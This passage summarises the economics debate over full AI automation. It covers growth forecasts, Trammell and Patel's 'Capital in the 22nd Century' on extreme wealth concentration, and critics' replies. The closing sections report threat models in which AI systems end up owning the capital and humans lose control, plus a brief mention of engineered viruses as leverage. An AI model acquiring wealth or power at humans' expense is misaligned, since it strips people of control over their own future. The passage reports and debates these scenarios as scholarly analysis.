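One of the 2025 notes applies the idea to full automation. In its example, growth jumps from 2% to 30% for 14 years as people buy more of a new good, until it takes up 66/67 of their spending. Productivity in making the new good then stops improving, while output of the old good starts to grow by 100% a year. Because the old good accounts for only 1/67 of spending, real GDP growth drops to about 1.5%, which is lower than before automation.

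A commenter objected that this is just the Baumol effect, in which industries with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of spending and lower the average growth rate. The same slowdown would occur if the new good had always been available but too expensive to buy. In that case, people's tastes would be causing the slowdown, and past growth would be a reasonable guide to the future.

Trammell was happy to call it "basically Baumol". But people who expect the Baumol effect to limit growth from AI usually have in mind goods that only humans can make, and his example works even if machines make everything. He also argued that it need not be a coincidence if new goods appear as old ones are automated, because the technology that automates the old goods may also make the new ones possible. A slowdown is therefore possible, but Trammell said he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed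 the direct boost from automation.

### How fast growth might become

The 2026 essay gives probabilities, unlike the review with Korinek. Trammell puts the chance at about 1 in 3 that something in fixed supply will permanently hold back real GDP before GDP growth has risen more than tenfold. The limit might be natural resources, historical artifacts, some aspect of governance or "the human touch".

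If everything is automated, Trammell's central estimate is that growth will peak at about a million to ten million times today's rate. He bases this on octopuses, some of which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so machines that reproduce at least as fast must be physically possible. He notes that octopuses can do this only with enough natural resources. The comparison also leaves out what people will want to buy, and he gives a one in four chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate even with full automation. Adding a quarter of the remaining two thirds to the original third gives even odds overall that growth stays within that limit.

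Ten times today's growth rate would still be about 20% a year, enough to double the economy in under four years. New goods could also keep measured growth low even while what people can make and do expands extremely fast, so Trammell suggests tracking other measures as well, such as energy use.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), models rapid near-term growth without full automation. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15% a year, and the labor share falls from 60% to 45%. Automated research contributes little because physical tasks still hold it back. The authors attach no probability to this scenario.

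## Capital in the 22nd Century and the replies to it

If machines earn nearly all income, what people receive depends on how much capital they own. Trammell and Patel took up the consequences in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published on December 29, 2025. They started from *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), in which the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars, wasteful heirs or heavy redistribution interrupt it. Their argument runs as follows:

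1. Rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns, so their capital grows faster than other people's.
2. This keeps making incomes more unequal only if capital's share of total income holds up as capital accumulates. Piketty thought that the share rises.
3. In the past, capital and labor were gross complements. When the rich accumulated capital, interest rates fell and wages rose, which limited inequality.
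4. Once machines can do all work, capital and labor become gross substitutes. Capital stays useful as it accumulates, and its share of income approaches 100%.
5. Without redistribution, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or their heirs, and in particular to those who save most and invest for the long run.

### Piketty and the past

The most direct evidence against Piketty comes from estimates of how easily capital replaces labor. Trammell and Patel cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues (2019) of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds that capital does not replace labor easily, at least in the United States. The roughly steady growth of the leading economies is also evidence against him. If labor had not been holding production back, each advance in technology could have permanently raised the growth rate, as it does when robots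 build robots.

Piketty relied on evidence from Britain and France in the mid-20th century, when capital was scarce relative to output but its share of income dipped. If capital and labor were complements, scarcity should have raised the share. Trammell and Patel offer several explanations for the dip, including unusually heavy regulation of capital at the time. They also cite Rognlie (2014), who excluded housing, corrected for depreciation and price changes, and found that the amount of capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions.

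A separate model by Restrepo (2025) supports the view of the future in "Capital in the 22nd Century". It describes an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. Humans may keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, and wages settle at the cost of the computing resources needed to reproduce what a person does. Labor's share of income still converges to zero.

### What would drive inequality up

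The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everybody has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (Trammell and Patel first gave 0.83 for wealth. Trammell corrected this on January 6, 2026, after the UBS report behind it had gone offline.) If everybody's wealth consisted of shares in one fund that owned all capital, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100%. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

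But people own different kinds of capital. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to the production of chips, robots or energy. Company shares should gain much more than such houses. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public stock that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%.

People who save more then grow ever richer relative to the rest. Suppose capital earns 30% a year and two families start equally rich. If one saves 90% of its income, its wealth grows by 27% a year. If the other saves 50%, its wealth grows by 15%. After 25 years, the first family is 12 times as rich as the second. Today, lower interest rates and higher wages limit the gap, but after full automation they no longer do.

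Large investors may also earn higher returns. Many firms grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time of the essay. Trammell and Patel attributed the rise mainly to assets such as proprietary technology, which outsiders struggle to value. They expected it to continue unless AI made such assets easier to price.

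By June 2026 Trammell was less worried. In a conversation that Patel hosted with him and the economist Alex Imas, he said that it was still not very hard to invest in the economy as a whole. He guessed that access would keep getting easier in the long run, and he thought even OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before too long.

Inequality between countries could also stop shrinking. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported equipment and know-how make their workers much more productive. If production no longer needs workers, each country's income per person will depend mainly on the capital it started with. Natural resources would help some countries, but such resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. In June, Trammell advised poor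 countries to invest in the global economy soon, through sovereign wealth funds or subsidies for their citizens' investments, without giving up on training.

Young people now build wealth by saving part of their wages. If wages become a negligible part of income, their wealth will depend on what they inherit from their parents and when. A family that spends its fortune would have almost no way to earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly.

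### Who would own the most

AI advisers would eventually make individual talent for investing unimportant, but the amount of risk people take would still matter. Suppose an investment doubles or halves each year with equal probability. Its average return is 25%, yet somebody who always invests everything typically ends up back where they started. Somebody who rebalances each year to keep half their money in cash typically earns about 6% a year. The Kelly rule, an investment formula, gives the share of one's money to invest for the fastest long-run growth, which is one half in this example. If everybody saves at the same rate and has the same investment opportunities, those who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

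The eventual owners are therefore likely to be people who start out rich, save nearly all their income, roughly follow the Kelly rule, and bind their heirs to do the same. Foundations that spend slowly also fit this description. At a 30% return, a US foundation could pay out the legal minimum of 5% of its assets each year and still grow by about 25%. Trammell recommends patience to donors as a way to do more good later, but in this scenario it would also give them a growing share of total wealth.

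### The proposed remedies

Patel introduced the essay on Trammell's Substack by saying that he and Trammell saw no obvious solution. Their main proposal is Piketty's, a progressive tax on capital in every country. They think redistribution should become easier in one respect, because governments will no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage work. But the tax would discourage saving, and when growth comes from accumulating capital, less saving means permanently slower growth. Trammell and Patel would accept slower growth to limit inequality.

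Owners could also move their capital abroad. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor could put all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would then have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return. Governments can discipline today's tax havens because the havens' economies are small. In 2010, the United States got Switzerland to abandon banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to banks that did not report American account holders. After full automation, a haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow all the countries trying to punish it. Trammell discussed a related question, whether autocracies could outgrow democracies, in a March 2026 interview with the research organization Forethought.

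A tax on large inheritances would probably do less to discourage saving than a tax on the living. People tend to care less about their heirs' money than about their own future spending, and about half of what they leave is money they did not live long enough to spend. Trammell and Patel would combine the tax with subsidies for small inheritances.

Taxing land and other natural resources would neither slow growth nor drive capital abroad. But the tax cannot raise more than the resources earn, which is about 5% of income if urban land is left out. That is too little to stop inequality from growing.

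Governments could also help small investors earn the returns large ones get. They could let banks invest deposits more freely, at the cost of an implicit subsidy through deposit insurance, or make it easier for firms to go public. Another option is to require rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth, as foundations must. Trammell and Patel admit this would amount to a clumsy 100% tax on saving above some level, and that people might get around it by "spending" on things close to investment, such as research.

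"Capital in the 22nd Century" also considers letting the state own all capital and share the income equally. State ownership would benefit from economies of scale, and AI entrepreneurs could still compete with one another. The paper's main reason for keeping private property is that widespread ownership also spreads power.

### Taxing consumption instead

Trammell and Patel called a progressive tax on capital or capital income "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. The economist Tom Holden objected that governments should tax consumption instead, because inequality in consumption is what matters.

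A flat consumption tax does not discourage saving. At a 30% return, someone who gives up $100 worth of goods today can buy $130 worth next year. That remains true if the government taxes spending at the same rate in both years. If it instead takes a quarter of capital income, the saver can buy only $122.50 worth.

On January 3, 2026, Trammell and Patel added a passage accepting that such a tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would cause no inefficiency in an economy that grows through capital alone. But they noted that it would only slow the concentration of ownership, which would eventually become complete unless the tax took a larger share of richer people's wealth. In the amended essay, they write that reducing inequality in wealth and pre-tax income requires redistributing capital, while a consumption tax is another way to reduce inequality in what people have after tax.

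In June, Trammell suggested taxing consumption and said that using a broad-based tax to buy company shares for everybody would probably be the right approach. Imas saw an advantage in giving people shares instead of a monthly check, since a later government could stop paying the check. The difficulty is knowing which companies' shares to buy.

### Whether capital's share would approach 100%

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, found it plausible that capital's share would rise but doubted that it would reach 100%. For capital to accumulate without end, its return must exceed the rate at which it loses value plus the reward that savers demand for waiting. Fast progress makes equipment obsolete quickly. If machines lose 30% of their value each year and savers want 3%, the return has to stay above 33% forever. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's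 share at 70% or 80%.

Robots that can each build half a robot a year, as in the earlier example, would meet that requirement. Scarce land could later lower their return, and Trammell sees a substantial chance of some lasting bottleneck. But obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than physical wear, because the new chip that makes an old one worthless also gives the next investor more computing power for the same money. Even if capital's share of income stopped rising at 80%, most income would still come from owning capital.

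Albrecht also argued that a capital tax would hurt workers. If savers require a certain after-tax return, they will accumulate less capital, and wages will be lower because each worker has less equipment. International coordination would not prevent this, since people can avoid the tax anywhere by saving less. Trammell and Patel had conceded that saving would fall, but they were writing about a world in which wages are a negligible part of income. Albrecht's objection matters most in the decades before wages become negligible.

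### Demand for human-made services

On January 9, 2026, Trammell and Patel added a definition of full automation, under which machines can make every good or service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People might still work, possibly for very high wages, so the argument can hold even if there are some jobs that only humans can do. The argument fails if people shift their spending toward human work fast enough as machine-made goods become plentiful.

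Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, described how that might happen. Customers may pay more for a service because a person provides part of it, as when a doctor delivers a diagnosis after machines have done everything else. In an experiment he took part in, people valued an art print much more if a human had made it and it was the only copy. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while the price of the AI-made print did not change. Imas thinks buyers no longer felt connected to the artist. If so, human work may sell for a high price only where it is personal, which would also limit how much of it each worker can sell.

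Trammell agreed that labor's share could rise or fall, but he expects it to fall because machines will make new things to buy. A Mongolian in the distant past might have predicted that, once horses, yogurt and yurts became abundant, people would spend all their money on singers. Instead, people found many other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible.

He also argued that a few people with unusual tastes could eventually determine how the economy's income is spent. People who never tire of what capital can provide, perhaps because they want to explore the universe, have more reason to save than other people. In the long run, they would own most of the wealth, and nearly all their spending would go to capital. Imas replied that rich people have historically accumulated fortunes and then spent them, often to win admiration. Trammell answered that people who want to keep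 accumulating already exist, but their heirs or foundations have so far spent the money. Imas accepted that the argument works for anybody who values accumulation for its own sake.

Neither side can settle the question with existing data. Imas pointed out that nobody has measured, job by job, how much more customers would pay to keep a human involved.

### Whether inequality would matter

In *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, asked why people should care who owns the robots if robots meet every material need. He suggested that Trammell and Patel were worried about relative status, since people judge what they have by comparing themselves with others. But he argued that if envy survives abundance, so will people's desire for other people's company and work, which will create jobs.

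In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said he would gladly let others own galaxies if he had a thousand times as much as he has now and did not age. He reported a follow-up in which Patel said such inequality would be hard to justify even if everybody had a very high income. Mowshowitz was more convinced by the danger that wealth turns into political power. That danger does not depend on envy, and human-made services would remove it only if they kept a large part of wealth out of the biggest owners' hands.

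### Whether people would still own the capital

Mowshowitz agreed that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, several of them unstated. The unstated ones are that people survive, remain in control of a world full of more capable machines, and keep their property for as long as the argument requires. He saw little reason to expect any of this. He quoted the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared relying on human property law in such a world to waving a written claim of ownership at the sea.

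Trammell and Patel said that they were only exploring what follows from Piketty's model and would not try to cover every effect of advanced AI. That limit is fair for a theoretical essay, but it means their forecast of who will own wealth in the future depends on assumptions they do not defend.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made the objection more specific in a comment under the essay. He expects AIs to own the capital and humans' share of it to fall to roughly zero. He relied on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), in which Beren doubted that people could live off an AI economy merely by owning it, even if they owned all the capital at the start. According to Kulveit, rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and AIs will know better than people which kinds to buy.

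Trammell and Patel had also suggested how ordinary people might keep political power after their work loses its value. People no longer needed for production may still be able to cause destruction, for example with engineered viruses, and societies might find a safer way to give everyone that kind of leverage. Kulveit replied that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines. If the threat did work, rulers would have a reason to reduce or confine the population.

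He developed the criticism in Kulveit (2026), *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, where he argued that economists take property rights for granted, although these rights depend on the state's power to enforce them. In the discussion below it, he put the chance that the essay's central assumptions hold at about 1 in 100. He also calculated that if an analysis depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten hold is only 0.6%. This treats the assumptions as independent, which they probably are not, since people's property is safer in a world where they keep control of AI.

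If AIs owned the capital, wealth could still concentrate among the owners who save most, but those owners would be AIs. Patel made a similar point in June, suggesting that competition would favor AIs and firms that want to grow over those that want human services. Trammell called the practice of trusting only humans to legislate and judge "transitional". He expected that once AI-run political systems became much more efficient, they would outcompete the others.
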